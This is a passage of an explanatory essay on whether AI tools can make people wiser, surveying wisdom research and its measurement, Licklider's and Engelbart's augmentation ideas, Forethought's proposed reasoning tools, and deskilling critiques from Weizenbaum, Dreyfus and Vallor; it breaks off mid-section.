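# Whether AI can make people wiser, and why earlier computing did not

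## What wisdom is and how it is measured

Since the 1960s, engineers and researchers have built computer systems to improve human judgement. Expert systems apply rules that specialists have written down. Decision support systems supply data, models or recommendations to a person who then decides. Other software helps groups argue and plan. Recommender systems choose what each user of a website sees, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or share. The latest addition is language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can converse, summarise and argue. Whether any of these can make people wiser depends partly on what wisdom is and whether anyone can measure it.

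Psychologists who study wisdom often give people a short problem and ask them to think aloud. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) gives the example of a 15-year-old girl who wants to move out of her family home immediately. The respondent has to say what one could consider and do. Suppose the girl has phoned her aunt for advice. A much cleverer aunt would compare rents and bus routes faster and notice sooner if the girl's story was inconsistent, but faster reasoning would not settle how much the girl's independence should count against her safety. The aunt also could not work out what the girl will want at 18, because leaving home would change what the girl is like. Knowing more about the girl's home would help more than reasoning faster, since the right advice may be completely different if someone there is hurting her. But the aunt first has to suspect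 that she is missing such a fact, and then ask in a way that the girl will answer.

Glück and Weststrate think a person probably needs a certain amount of intelligence to act wisely, but that more beyond that is unlikely to bring more wisdom. Dong (2021), in *What Are the Necessary Conditions for Wisdom?*, analysed data from 298 online participants and found intelligence to be a necessary condition for wisdom as measured by performance tests. But *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, a meta-analysis, found only a weak overall correlation (about .15) between intelligence and wisdom in rated answers, and no detectable correlation with self-reported wisdom.

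### Problems that calculation cannot settle

In 2026 Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, proposed an account that starts from the problems wisdom is for. They call a problem intractable if analytic techniques such as optimisation do not work on it, and they list seven ways in which that can happen:

- Incommensurable: the values at stake share no common scale, like the girl's freedom and her safety.
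- Transformative: the outcome may change what the person wants.
- Radically uncertain: nobody can list the possible outcomes, so nobody can put odds on them.
- Chaotic: small differences at the start lead to large differences later.
- Nonstationary: the process behind the events keeps changing, and past frequencies mislead.
- Out of distribution: the situation lies far beyond anyone's experience.
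- Computationally explosive: a best answer is calculable in principle, but only with infeasible resources.

Faster computers help directly with the last of these, and more data may help when a situation is merely unfamiliar. Neither helps much with incommensurable values or with choices that change the person making them.

People cope with intractable problems using what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which are ways of producing a candidate answer. Many are heuristics, rules of thumb such as "prioritise family relationships" that use a few pieces of information and ignore the rest. People also use narratives, building a causal story from experience and analogy to imagine how things might go. Formal procedures such as a medical risk score count as well. Everyone has many such strategies, and they conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both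 decent advice, but nothing in either proverb helps a person choose between them.

Choosing between them takes metacognition, the management of one's own thinking. The kind that matters for wisdom is perspectival metacognition, which means noticing what one does not know, seeking other viewpoints and fitting the method to the situation. Johnson and colleagues name six such strategies. Three mostly concern knowledge: intellectual humility, scenario flexibility (considering several ways events could unfold) and context adaptability (seeing how a case resembles or differs from others). The other three involve other people: epistemic deference (yielding to someone who knows better), perspective seeking and viewpoint balancing (reconciling interests that diverge). Checking one's arithmetic is also metacognition, but it is not perspectival, because arithmetic has a right answer.

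One of the article's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who does not understand her patient's symptoms. She uses metacognition first to seek inputs. She recognises that her own experience and a risk-scoring algorithm are not enough here and that a junior colleague knows more about the patient's history, so she consults him. She then uses metacognition to resolve the conflict this creates between two generally sound rules, "trust your judgement" and "trust knowledgeable experts". She considers whether her colleague's knowledge bears on what is unusual about this patient, concludes that it does, and adopts his view.

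The third job is to monitor outcomes, which means checking that the chosen strategy has produced a sensible result. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a mother who tells her quarrelling children to compromise, but who would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. Similarly, Daphne would reconsider if her colleague's explanation implied a treatment that was plainly dangerous for this patient.

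### Where the common good comes in

The article mainly argues for building machines with these abilities. Its account of human wisdom combines older theories, which don't all emphasize the same things.

The Berlin model, developed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives knowledge a larger role. In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) define wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life, and they assess it by five criteria. Any expert would need the first two, rich factual knowledge and rich procedural knowledge, in some form. The other three are specific to wisdom: awareness of the contexts and stages of a life, tolerance of differences in values, and the ability to recognise and manage uncertainty. These three already include much of perspectival metacognition. Balance theory focuses on the solution a person reaches. In *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, Sternberg argues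 that a wise solution balances a person's own interests, other people's and wider ones, over the short and the long term. It also balances adapting to one's surroundings, changing them and moving to new ones.

Sternberg includes the common good in the definition of wisdom, so someone who applies great experience and intelligence to purely selfish ends is not wise. Baltes and Staudinger also consider personal and collective well-being, and they say that tolerating other values does not mean full relativism, but none of their five criteria measures the common good separately. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that wisdom involves more than metacognition and that most models treat concern for others as central. They suggest one possible reason is that serving the common good may often be the best policy even for self-interested people when they deal with each other repeatedly or have reputations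 to keep.

That suggestion doesn't seem to account for the moral part of wisdom. A fraudster can be humble about what he knows, curious about how his victims see things and quick to abandon a failing plan, and he may never meet the same victim twice. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* deals with such cases by giving wisdom two components, perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations. A similar working definition of wisdom is the ability to handle, with regard for others' interests, problems that calculation cannot settle because values conflict, odds are unknown or the situation is new.

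### Rated answers and questionnaires

In performance measures of wisdom, people respond to a problem in speech or writing, and trained raters score the response. The Berlin test uses dilemmas like the girl's and the five criteria above. In the Wise Reasoning Paradigm, associated with the psychologist Igor Grossmann, people are given stories about personal or societal conflicts and explain how they might unfold and why. Raters look for signs of humility, attention to other perspectives and awareness of change. Questionnaires are much cheaper. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale has 21 items about a recent conflict, such as whether respondents put themselves in the other person's shoes, while other scales cover character in general.

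Rated answers show what a person can say about a problem, which may differ from what that person would do. Glück and Weststrate cite evidence that people reason more wisely about the same problem when they imagine it happening to someone else. *How to measure wisdom*, a comparison of five measures, found none of them entirely convincing and notes that neither the scales nor the tasks seriously engage people's emotions. *Gender Effect on Views of Wisdom and Wisdom Levels* adds that performance tests tend to reward cognitive ability and neglect the moral worth of the solution. Language models also make wise answers easier to fake, because raters score text, and a person who pastes in a fluent machine-written paragraph about uncertainty and other people's viewpoints could score well without having thought about either.

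Questionnaires are a flawed way to measure wisdom. Wise people may be more aware of their blind spots, and so may rate themselves lower than foolish people do. Respondents also like to look good, and most scales cover typical behaviour, although wisdom matters most in rare and difficult moments.

Glück and Weststrate report that correlations between measures of wisdom seldom exceed .30, even between two questionnaires or two performance tests, so a gain on one measure is only weak evidence of a gain on another. They think the instruments are at fault and the concepts are compatible. In one of their studies, independent raters scored interviews about difficult events in people's lives against four different theories of wisdom. Those ratings correlated at .70 to .80 with each other, and above .60 with the impressions of untrained students. This gives their view some support, although an articulate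 storyteller might impress every rater whatever the theory. Wisdom also lacks an outside standard to check the measures against. In firefighting, as Glück and Weststrate note, experts can agree that a good performance brings the fire under control safely and efficiently, and can work backwards from there.

### Whether practice can make people wiser

*Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can train wise reasoning in daily life by keeping a diary about themselves in the third person. Each day a computer program asked participants which social events they had experienced, picked one (preferring an unpleasant one) and prompted them to describe it and their thoughts about it. Participants were randomly assigned to write in the first person ("I think") or the third ("Chris thinks", for someone named Chris). Writing in the third person was meant to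 create distance and make people less attached to their own point of view.

Before and after the diary period, everyone recalled a recent conflict or irritating encounter and wrote about it without being told to use the third person. Raters who did not know which group a writer belonged to scored each text from 1 to 5 on five themes: humility, recognition of change, other people's perspectives, search for compromise and search for a resolution. In the first experiment, participants kept the diary for four weeks, completed about nine training entries on average, and were tested in a laboratory a week later. In the second, participants kept the diary for one week and were tested online the day after. The second experiment also added a group that kept the diary without instructions about pronouns. Effect sizes are in *r*, where .10 is conventionally small and .30 large.

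| | Four-week experiment | One-week experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 149 | 406 |
| Change with third-person diary | .117 | .186 |
| Change with first-person diary | .019 (not significant) | .102 |
| Change with diary, no pronoun instruction | no such group | .089 |
| Third-person group against each other group, afterwards | .052 (not significant) | .080 |

In the four-week experiment, the third-person writers improved and the first-person writers did not. That difference in improvement was significant (*r* = .084), but the groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The larger one-week experiment did find a significant difference in scores afterwards, but it was small, with an *r* of .08, which corresponds to less than one per cent of the variation in scores. Everyone in that experiment improved somewhat, which may reflect the benefits of keeping any diary at all. Neither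 experiment had a group without a diary, so neither can show how much of the improvement came from keeping one.

Grossmann and colleagues describe the effects as small to moderate and say independent replication is needed before anyone can be confident in them. They studied conflicts between individuals among English-speaking North Americans, and leave open whether the training would carry over to politics or money. But the final test came without the third-person prompt, so participants made any improvement without its help. Many studies of computer tools lack such a test. Wise reasoning, as raters score it in short written reflections, appears to be trainable to a small degree.

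### Scoring judgements against outcomes

Some judgements can be checked against a standard, which researchers call ground truth. Forecasts are the clearest case, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. Calibration is the match between how confident someone says they are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

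The Brier score rewards forecasters for being honest about uncertainty. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and the second is the unpredictability of the event, which the forecaster cannot remove. With *q* at 0.8, a forecaster who says 80% can expect 0.16, and one who says 100% can expect 0.20. The score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones, which calibration alone does not require. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

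Johnson and colleagues observe that tests of metacognition have concentrated on calibration because it is much easier to study than the rest of wisdom. If the girl's aunt predicted that her niece would be back home within a month, researchers could check the prediction against what happened, but they could not check her view of how much a 15-year-old's independence is worth that way.

### Helping someone judge and judging for them

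A machine could contribute to the aunt's decision in two ways. In augmentation, it helps her think but leaves the judgement to her. It could ask what she knows about the girl's reasons, point out whom she has not yet heard from, or sketch how things might look in a year. In delegation, the machine forms the judgement. It could recommend that the girl stay with a relative until the end of term, and the aunt would then accept or reject that recommendation. The diary program was a very simple case of augmentation, since it chose the event and supplied the prompt but left all the reflecting to the writer. The distinction can blur in use, because Daphne treats her risk score as one input among several, while a busier doctor might simply do what the same score implies.

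Evidence about any such tool has to answer three questions, and an answer to one of them does not carry over to the others.

1. Is judgement better with the tool? This calls for a comparison between people who have the tool and people who do not, on the same problems. Delegation to an accurate machine could pass this test even if the user learned nothing.
2. Is the person better without it? Here the test has to come after the tool is gone, as it did in the diary experiments. People might keep a skill that they practised with the tool, or lose one that they stopped exercising.
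3. Is the group better? Organisations and publics reach beliefs and decisions together, and studying them takes further measures, such as ratings of the quality of discussion. If everyone consults the same adviser, each person's judgement may improve while their mistakes become more alike, and then the group has fewer members in a position to notice when the adviser is wrong.

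## The case that better tools make people wiser

The oldest argument for using computers to make people wiser is that people often judge badly because their tools are poor. On this view, most people have enough intelligence but lack the time, information and working methods to use it well, and computers could help with all three.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who moved into computing, came to this view partly by studying himself. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that in the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. At one point he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way. He spent several hours converting the data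 into comparable form, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

Licklider studied only himself and admitted the sample was inadequate. But he noticed that he chose what to work on largely by how much clerical effort it would take, and this may matter more for judgement than the hours he lost to clerical work. Someone who avoids a question because it is tedious to research never finds out whether the answer would have changed their mind.

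Licklider proposed a close partnership between people and computers, which he called symbiosis. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, evaluate the results and handle very improbable situations that no programmer had foreseen. The computer would retrieve information, plot graphs, run simulations and test models against data. It would make only elementary evaluations of possible actions, and only where there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. This is mostly augmentation, with a little delegation. It leaves conflicts of values and unfamiliar situations to people, who would have more time for them. Licklider assumed that people would use the time to think better, but they might just as easily do more work at the same depth.

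Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, make a similar argument for complementarity, which means a person and an AI together doing better than either alone. They argue that AI can process far more data than people can, while people contribute emotional understanding, care and responsibility. They also wrote that AI could not interpret the nuances of human language, a claim that quickly became outdated. Any argument that relies on a list of things only humans can do can become outdated in the same way. Licklider already thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and that the period of partnership might last anywhere from 10 to 500 years.

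### Engelbart's system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had broader aims. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he set out to help people understand and solve complex problems, including those of diplomats, executives and social scientists, "whether the problem situation exists for twenty minutes or twenty years". He thought intelligence was unlikely to be the limit on a person's effectiveness, which fits the later finding that intelligence correlates only weakly with rated wisdom.

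Engelbart argued that nobody in a modern society thinks with their bare brain. He therefore wanted to improve a whole system, which he labelled H-LAM/T: a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. The parts other than the human are:

- Artefacts: physical objects for comfort, for handling materials or for handling symbols, from pencils to computers.
- Language: the concepts into which a person divides the world, and the symbols attached to them.
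- Methodology: the methods, procedures and strategies with which a person organises work towards a goal.
- Training: whatever brings the person's skill with the other three to the point where they are useful.

Engelbart gives the example of writing an important memo. The writer has to plan it, develop the content, compose the text, produce a copy and distribute it. The writer can do the first three steps mentally for a short memo, but needs notes and several drafts for a complicated one. The writer also needs what Engelbart calls an executive capability, the ability to decide which steps to take and when. People make these decisions by habit, rules of thumb, prejudice, learned method and intuition. This capability is close to what Johnson and colleagues call metacognition, so Engelbart's system has a place for wisdom. But the capability belongs to the methodology, and a better artefact improves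 it only indirectly.

To explain how that might happen, Engelbart imagined a writing machine with a pen-shaped scanner. When the writer swept the scanner over a typed line, the machine would retype it in a new draft. Copying would take so little effort that the writer could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. The writer could then follow more complicated trains of thought, which would make more elaborate working methods practical. Engelbart expected a small improvement in a basic ability to improve everything that depends on it in this way.

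### The brick and the pencil

Engelbart also suspected that such tools change how people think. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a language limits how its speakers see the world. Engelbart's "Neo-Whorfian" hypothesis was that the means people use to handle symbols outside their heads directly affect both their language and how effectively they can do intellectual work.

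Engelbart found it simpler to test a worse tool than a better one. He and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely than with an ordinary pencil, and had to write larger if they wanted to hurry. Copying a passage twice tired the hand and arm. Engelbart then asked how a civilisation would have developed if people could write only this way. He thought record keeping, and with it commerce and government, would have taken a different form. He also thought fewer people would have written out long, careful arguments, and that people would have developed different concepts.

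The experiment was only about handwriting. Engelbart's conclusions about thought and civilisation are conjecture, and he adopted the hypothesis "for the sake of discussion". Even if bad tools harm thinking, improving them may stop helping at some point.

### Developing tools and methods together

Engelbart expected the quickest gains to come from giving people a computer with a display and from developing new methods of thinking and working that took advantage of it. In *Working Together*, Engelbart and Lehtman (1988) call the equipment the tool system and include the methods in the human system, along with skills, customs, procedures, training and the structure of organisations. New technology directly improves only the tool system, but the best design for each system depends on the other, so the two have to develop together.

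Engelbart and Lehtman based this partly on experience in Engelbart's laboratory, whose members developed the technology and tested it on themselves. As soon as they got used to one way of working, they replaced it. They had to learn new roles and change their attitudes, and they saw in themselves the resistance to change that they expected in other organisations. They brought in psychologists and social scientists to observe and help, and considered them as important as the engineers. Later products adopted the laboratory's mouse and parts of its software, but much less of its thinking about methods.

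Engelbart (1992), in *Toward High-Performance Organizations*, adds that nobody could redesign all of this at once, because too much of it depends on people. He recommends investing in the ability to improve, a strategy he calls bootstrapping. An organisation that improves its ordinary work gets a single gain. If it gets better at making improvements, later gains come faster, and if it also gets better at raising that rate, the rate itself grows faster.

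Research on groups gives some support to the emphasis on methods. Cui and Yasseri cite work which found that a group's general ability across tasks is not strongly correlated with the average intelligence of its members. It was higher in groups whose members were more sensitive to each other and shared the conversation more evenly. But the claim that tools and methods must develop together makes the case hard to refute. If a tool fails to improve anyone's judgement, its supporters can always reply that working methods haven't caught up. A fair test would have to specify the methods and training in advance.

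### Why language models change the case

Forethought, a research organisation focused on the transition to advanced AI, has published the most detailed recent version of this argument. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) lists 19 possible tools, 13 of which Forethought described further in three articles between December 2025 and February 2026. Forethought compares developing AI to landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock to see what happens: "If you survive, it's because you were lucky, not because you were wise." The Future of Life Foundation, which helps to start new organisations, ran its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* in 2025 for similar reasons. It worries that leaders may misunderstand a fast-changing situation or fail to coordinate, and thinks that modern AI makes much better tools possible.

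The main change since Engelbart's time is that computers can now use ordinary language. Licklider thought the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to the partnership he proposed between people and computers. He pointed out that people give each other goals, while programmers had to give computers the exact steps. He also doubted that military commanders or company presidents could be away from work long enough to learn to type. Users of Engelbart's system had to learn short commands and, to use it fully, a five-finger keyset.

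Users of a language model can describe a problem as they would to a colleague and no longer have to encode it for the machine. The model can also read speeches, diaries and reports that nobody wrote for a computer. Most of Licklider's clerical work was finding material and converting it into a usable form, and a model can now do much of that from a one-sentence request.

Using ordinary English to work with computers may also have drawbacks. Licklider mentions the common opinion that programming forces people to think clearly, and someone who can give a computer a vague worry in a vague sentence doesn't have to. Engelbart thought it unlikely that English was the best language for solving problems, and he hoped that computers would lead people to a better one, which a conversation in ordinary English doesn't do. Forethought points out that people often find it hard to put everything relevant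 to a real decision into words, so getting enough context into the system remains one of the main technical problems.

### Reliability tracking

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes tools that help people work out what to trust. One, reliability tracking, addresses the habit of believing people who sound confident without checking whether they were right before. Pundits can make bold predictions that fail and then make new ones, and politicians can promise impossible things because voters won't remember.

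The system would start from a database of someone's past public statements. A language model would pick out specific claims, date them and sort them into statements of fact, predictions and promises. It would compare the statements of fact with primary sources and the predictions with what happened, and check whether the person kept the promises on time. The user would see ratings in a browser, with a warning next to unreliable speakers, and could check how the system reached each rating. It might show, for instance, that a company's chief executive is accurate about sales but regularly promises products sooner than the company delivers them.

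Many statements are too vague to score directly. If a finance minister says that inflation will "soon be under control", the score depends on what "soon" and "control" mean. Forethought suggests averaging the scores for the plausible readings, weighted by how plausible each one is. For controversial subjects, it suggests that users could choose which sources to trust, though two partisans might then each get a tracker that confirms what they already believe. Speakers could also protect their scores by saying only boring things or deleting old mistakes, so Forethought would track those habits too. It estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on the depth. Even the higher cost would be small per reader if thousands shared the result.

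### Reflection scaffolding

People make decisions they regret even when they have all the facts. They may be under pressure or not have worked out what they want. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described rough research note on personal decisions, proposes an AI coach for these cases.

The coach would build a psychological map of the user from whatever they chose to share, such as journals, voice notes, video and a calendar. The map would be encrypted and stored on the user's own device, and the user and coach would agree on the kind of support the user wanted. The user would do most of the talking. The model would work mostly in the background, occasionally asking a question, repeating something the user had said, or pushing back where something seemed wrong. Someone considering a job in another city might notice that they had talked about the salary for ten minutes without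 mentioning their partner. The coach would also help users separate what they want from what they think they should want, and suggest small experiments and later check-ins. It would refer anyone in a mental health crisis to expert help.

This resembles the diary program described above, which produced small gains. A coach that responds to what someone writes might do better than a fixed prompt. But the people who most need to reflect may be the least willing to start, and Forethought is particularly concerned about those in governments and AI companies whose blind spots affect everyone else.

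Forethought wants to judge such tools by whether users endorse their decisions later, after careful reflection, rather than by how pleased they are at the time. That is a better standard, but meeting it isn't the same as being wise because, as Forethought acknowledges, people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world.

### Scenario planning on tap

In scenario planning, people work through several ways the future could unfold. This usually takes workshops and a lot of expert time, so people make most decisions without it and plan only for the future they expect. *Design sketches* (Forethought, 2026), an article on strategic awareness, describes a tool that would make scenario planning quick and cheap. The tool is aimed at what Johnson and colleagues call scenario flexibility.

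1. The user describes a situation and an action they are considering. The system asks about missing details, which the user can fix or leave open as variables.
2. A model identifies the main people, organisations and forces involved, with background research where necessary.
3. The simulation moves forward in time. Models play the different actors, as in a role-playing game, and another model acts as game master and judges the effects of their choices.
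4. The system repeats this hundreds of times and looks for patterns across the runs.
5. The user sees how often the main outcomes occurred and which events they turned on, and can ask what would happen if something were different.

Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then. Developers can test the system on historical situations or compare it with expert forecasts, but Forethought accepts that these checks don't fully settle whether the system has captured how the world works or has only produced coherent stories. If the game master underestimates how often governments give way to protests, every run will contain the same mistake, and a thousand runs will only make the wrong percentage look more precise. Forethought hopes that improvements in AI forecasting will make the game master's judgements more realistic. It also argues that even an unvalidated tool could be useful if it gets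 people to consider more possibilities.

In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a reader with experience of scenario planning objected that the process is often worth more than the output, because much of the benefit comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If a computer gives them four options, they may lose the skill of imagining others, and nobody will contribute their unwritten knowledge of the organisation. The reply was that tools should help people do more scenario planning themselves. The reader agreed with the aim but wondered whether a busy organisation would spend the saved time that way. Licklider's argument has the same gap between saving time and using it to think, and better software alone cannot close it.

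### What exists so far

The Future of Life Foundation set up its fellowship to turn ideas like these into working projects. It offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, from July to October 2025, and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows were to produce roadmaps and prototypes of tools for reasoning and coordination, and to present them to possible funders at the end. In another comment exchange on Forethought's newsletter, someone answering for the programme wrote that several projects were continuing, some with the Foundation's support, and that further fellowships were uncertain. A project's survival and funding are weak evidence that it improves its users' judgment.

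For the three tools above, the position in early 2026 was roughly this:

| Tool | What existed | What remained a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability tracking | Early prototypes | A tracker that the public trusts and uses, and more honest speakers as a result |
| Reflection scaffolding | Many people using ordinary chatbots for something similar | A specialised coach that leads to decisions people still endorse later |
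| Scenario planning on tap | Models able to write and run scenarios cheaply, and at least one project, Deep Future | Simulations that reliably show what drives real events |

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note if enough readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. In 2025, bots began to write some of these notes under the same approval process. Forethought takes this as proof that AI can write notes that people find helpful for at least some kinds of post. This evidence doesn't show whether readers become better at judging misleading posts that have no note.

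### Better analysis for bad aims

These tools might help the wrong people just as much. A fraudster could use scenario planning to find out which lie would last longest, and a reflective coach to stay calm while telling it. Forethought calls its tools for strategic awareness "double-edged swords". It worries that they could help people scheme at others' expense and that, if more computing power keeps improving foresight, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Its best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people had access, but it calls this a judgement call worth revisiting. It also warns of "fallen angels", tools closely related to its personal ones that would manipulate or constrain people's choices.

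Forethought's better answer is that some tools help honest people more than dishonest ones. It describes two stable states of a society. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public information is honest and people investigate suspected lies, so honesty is usually the best policy. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is unremarkable and liars seldom face serious consequences, so people keep lying. Reliability tracking could move a society towards the high-honesty equilibrium because it makes a record of false statements easy to find, and honest speakers have little to fear from such a record.

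Suppose a lie brings a gain *G*, others discover it with probability *p*, and the liar loses *L* if discovered. Lying benefits the liar on average whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. A tracker raises *p*, but in a low-honesty society *L* is small because few people care about lying, so even certain discovery may not deter anyone. The tracker would therefore work best where people already value honesty, unless seeing the records also made people care more about it. Unreliable speakers would also have good reason to attack the ratings or set up rival ones, as Forethought expects them to. And a tracker covers only what people say in public under their own names, so it would do nothing about a fraudster who plans in private and lies to one victim at a time.

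## The case that wisdom comes only from practice

According to an old view, people become wise by acting, living with the consequences and reflecting on what happened. Nobody can do that for someone else, so on this view no machine can supply wisdom, however much information it holds. People who argue for better tools assume instead that people will judge better once they have more information and time.

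### Aristotle's practical wisdom

The view goes back to book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom (*phronesis*) from theoretical knowledge (*episteme*) and from skill in making things (*techne*). Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about how to live and to act accordingly. It requires knowledge of particular cases as well as general truths. Aristotle gives the example of someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest but doesn't know which meats are light. That person is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is good for people.

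People learn such particulars from experience, which takes time. Aristotle thought this was why young people can be excellent at geometry but do not seem to have practical wisdom. He also distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever one aims at, and held that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good.

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor (2013) uses honesty to explain how practice is supposed to form character. Learners first tell the truth under the guidance of someone who is already honest. With enough repetition, they see for themselves why honesty is good and learn whom to tell, when and how much. Skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient. A doctor may know how to break bad news kindly but not bother to do it, or do it only when a superior is watching.

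*Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI* (Turekian, Gabel and Martin, 2026) applies Aristotle's idea to an imagined student who uses AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The analysis is clear and logical, but it leaves out the area's poor refrigeration, intermittent electricity and low public trust, which would almost certainly make the strategy fail. Someone who had run a clinic there would probably have noticed these problems. But a student without AI might have missed them too, and a language model might have listed them if asked what could go wrong.

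### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became worried about machine judgement because of a program he had written. ELIZA, which he published in 1966, picked keywords out of what a user typed and turned the sentence into a reply, usually a question. It was best known for imitating a psychotherapist, a role in which it could plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) reports that some of his colleagues asked for privacy so they could confide in it, and that psychiatrists suggested using such programs with patients.

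Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of Weizenbaum's 1976 book of the same name, explains his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation, which can ultimately be programmed. Choosing comes from judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. A program could decide which room within a bus ride of school is cheapest for the 15-year-old who wants to leave home, but whether her freedom matters more than her safety would be a choice.

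Weizenbaum thought people know some things only because they have human bodies, and others only because other people have treated them as human beings. The girl's aunt, for example, may remember slamming a door at that age and hoping that someone would come after her. Weizenbaum also warned in 1972 that if no human is responsible for what a machine says, nobody has any basis for challenging it (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). Berry traces part of this thinking to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that policymakers proud of their rationality "did not judge; they calculated".

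Weizenbaum made two separate claims. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), a review of his book, quotes the first: since nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" leaves open the possibility that better computers could be given such tasks. His second claim is that computers, however much they improve, must always reach judicial and psychiatric decisions on a basis that no human should accept, even when the decisions are correct.

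The philosopher James Moor rejected the second claim in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979), arguing that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A well-informed outsider can judge well, and a computer that has never had an infection might still be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also pointed out that "basis" could mean either the machine's inner workings or the reasons it gives, and people can examine those reasons much as they examine a professor's reasons for a grade. The one permanent limit he accepted was that computers should not decide people's basic goals and values.

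Moor's reply seems right about "necessarily", because Weizenbaum never shows that every reason a computer could give must be unacceptable. Angus found a related gap in that Weizenbaum describes what calculation leaves out but does not explain the judgement that should replace it. But Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, reads the limit as an ethical question about which problems a society considers suitable for computers, which a machine's competence would not settle.

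Both men were mostly arguing about delegation. Even if Weizenbaum is right that no court should hand sentencing over to a machine, a judge might still become wiser by arguing through a difficult case with one.

### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people grasp a situation as a whole and pick out what matters without working through rules. According to Moor, he concluded that further significant progress in AI was extremely unlikely, but that prediction was wrong. Moor illustrated Dreyfus's point with an ambiguous sentence full of puns that a language model can now explain easily.

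Dreyfus's account of how people learn does not depend on the prediction. He and his brother Stuart described five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor has named, and an advanced beginner also listens to the engine. Competent drivers must choose what to pay attention to, and they feel responsible for the result. Experts respond to the road without consulting rules. *Reviving Phronesis in Strategic Management* describes strategists moving through the same stages and links the expert's intuition to practical wisdom.

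This explains why good advice may do little for a beginner, who has to use a rule in many situations before seeing where it fails. But the novice driver has an instructor, so the model doesn't rule out help. The model also fits driving better than the problems that call for wisdom. A driver who brakes too late finds out at once, whereas the aunt may never learn whether different advice would have been better for her niece. Where feedback is this poor, long experience could make people more confident without improving their judgment.

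### Vallor on moral deskilling

Vallor worries that people will lose moral skills they no longer practise. In her 2013 paper on automated weapons, she argues that soldiers learn to use force ethically by repeatedly judging when and how to use it. If machines make those judgements, soldiers lose the practice, and she thinks this remains a significant risk even when a human supervises and can intervene. She compares this loss with the way automated tools devalued machinists' skills. She also thinks moral skill is worth having for its own sake, so its loss would be regrettable even if machines made every decision correctly.

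In 2015 Vallor extended the argument to social media and care robots, and said that technology could also raise moral skill. She had already written that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. Ess also worries about "no-skilling", where people never get the chance to acquire a skill. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd responds to Vallor that the structure of institutions can also be a source of ethical deskilling. A junior officer who is only allowed to follow a checklist gets little practice in moral judgement, with or without AI.

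Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* (2024) adds that AI systems reflect the patterns in past human decisions. In a speech published in New Humanist (2024), she said that only human moral imagination and wisdom can find new paths for society, but that AI itself is not the problem. *AI & relationships*, a set of reading notes on the book, warns that people who hand over too much of this work may get out of practice at making hard ethical decisions and imagining very different futures.

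Vallor also argues in the book that AI stands outside the "space of reasons", where people offer each other reasons and weigh them. According to a review for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, she bases this on AI's opaqueness, because a user cannot discuss an AI's programming with it when it has no conception of its own program. The review contrasts her with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought every system rests on some black box. People cannot inspect their own brains either, and they often invent reasons after the fact. If a language model suggests that the girl may be afraid of someone at home, the aunt can consider that reason and look into it, whatever process produced it.

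### Managers under time pressure

In 2026 Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues published a detailed version of the deskilling argument in the *Academy of Management Review*. Their subject is the practical wisdom of managers. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

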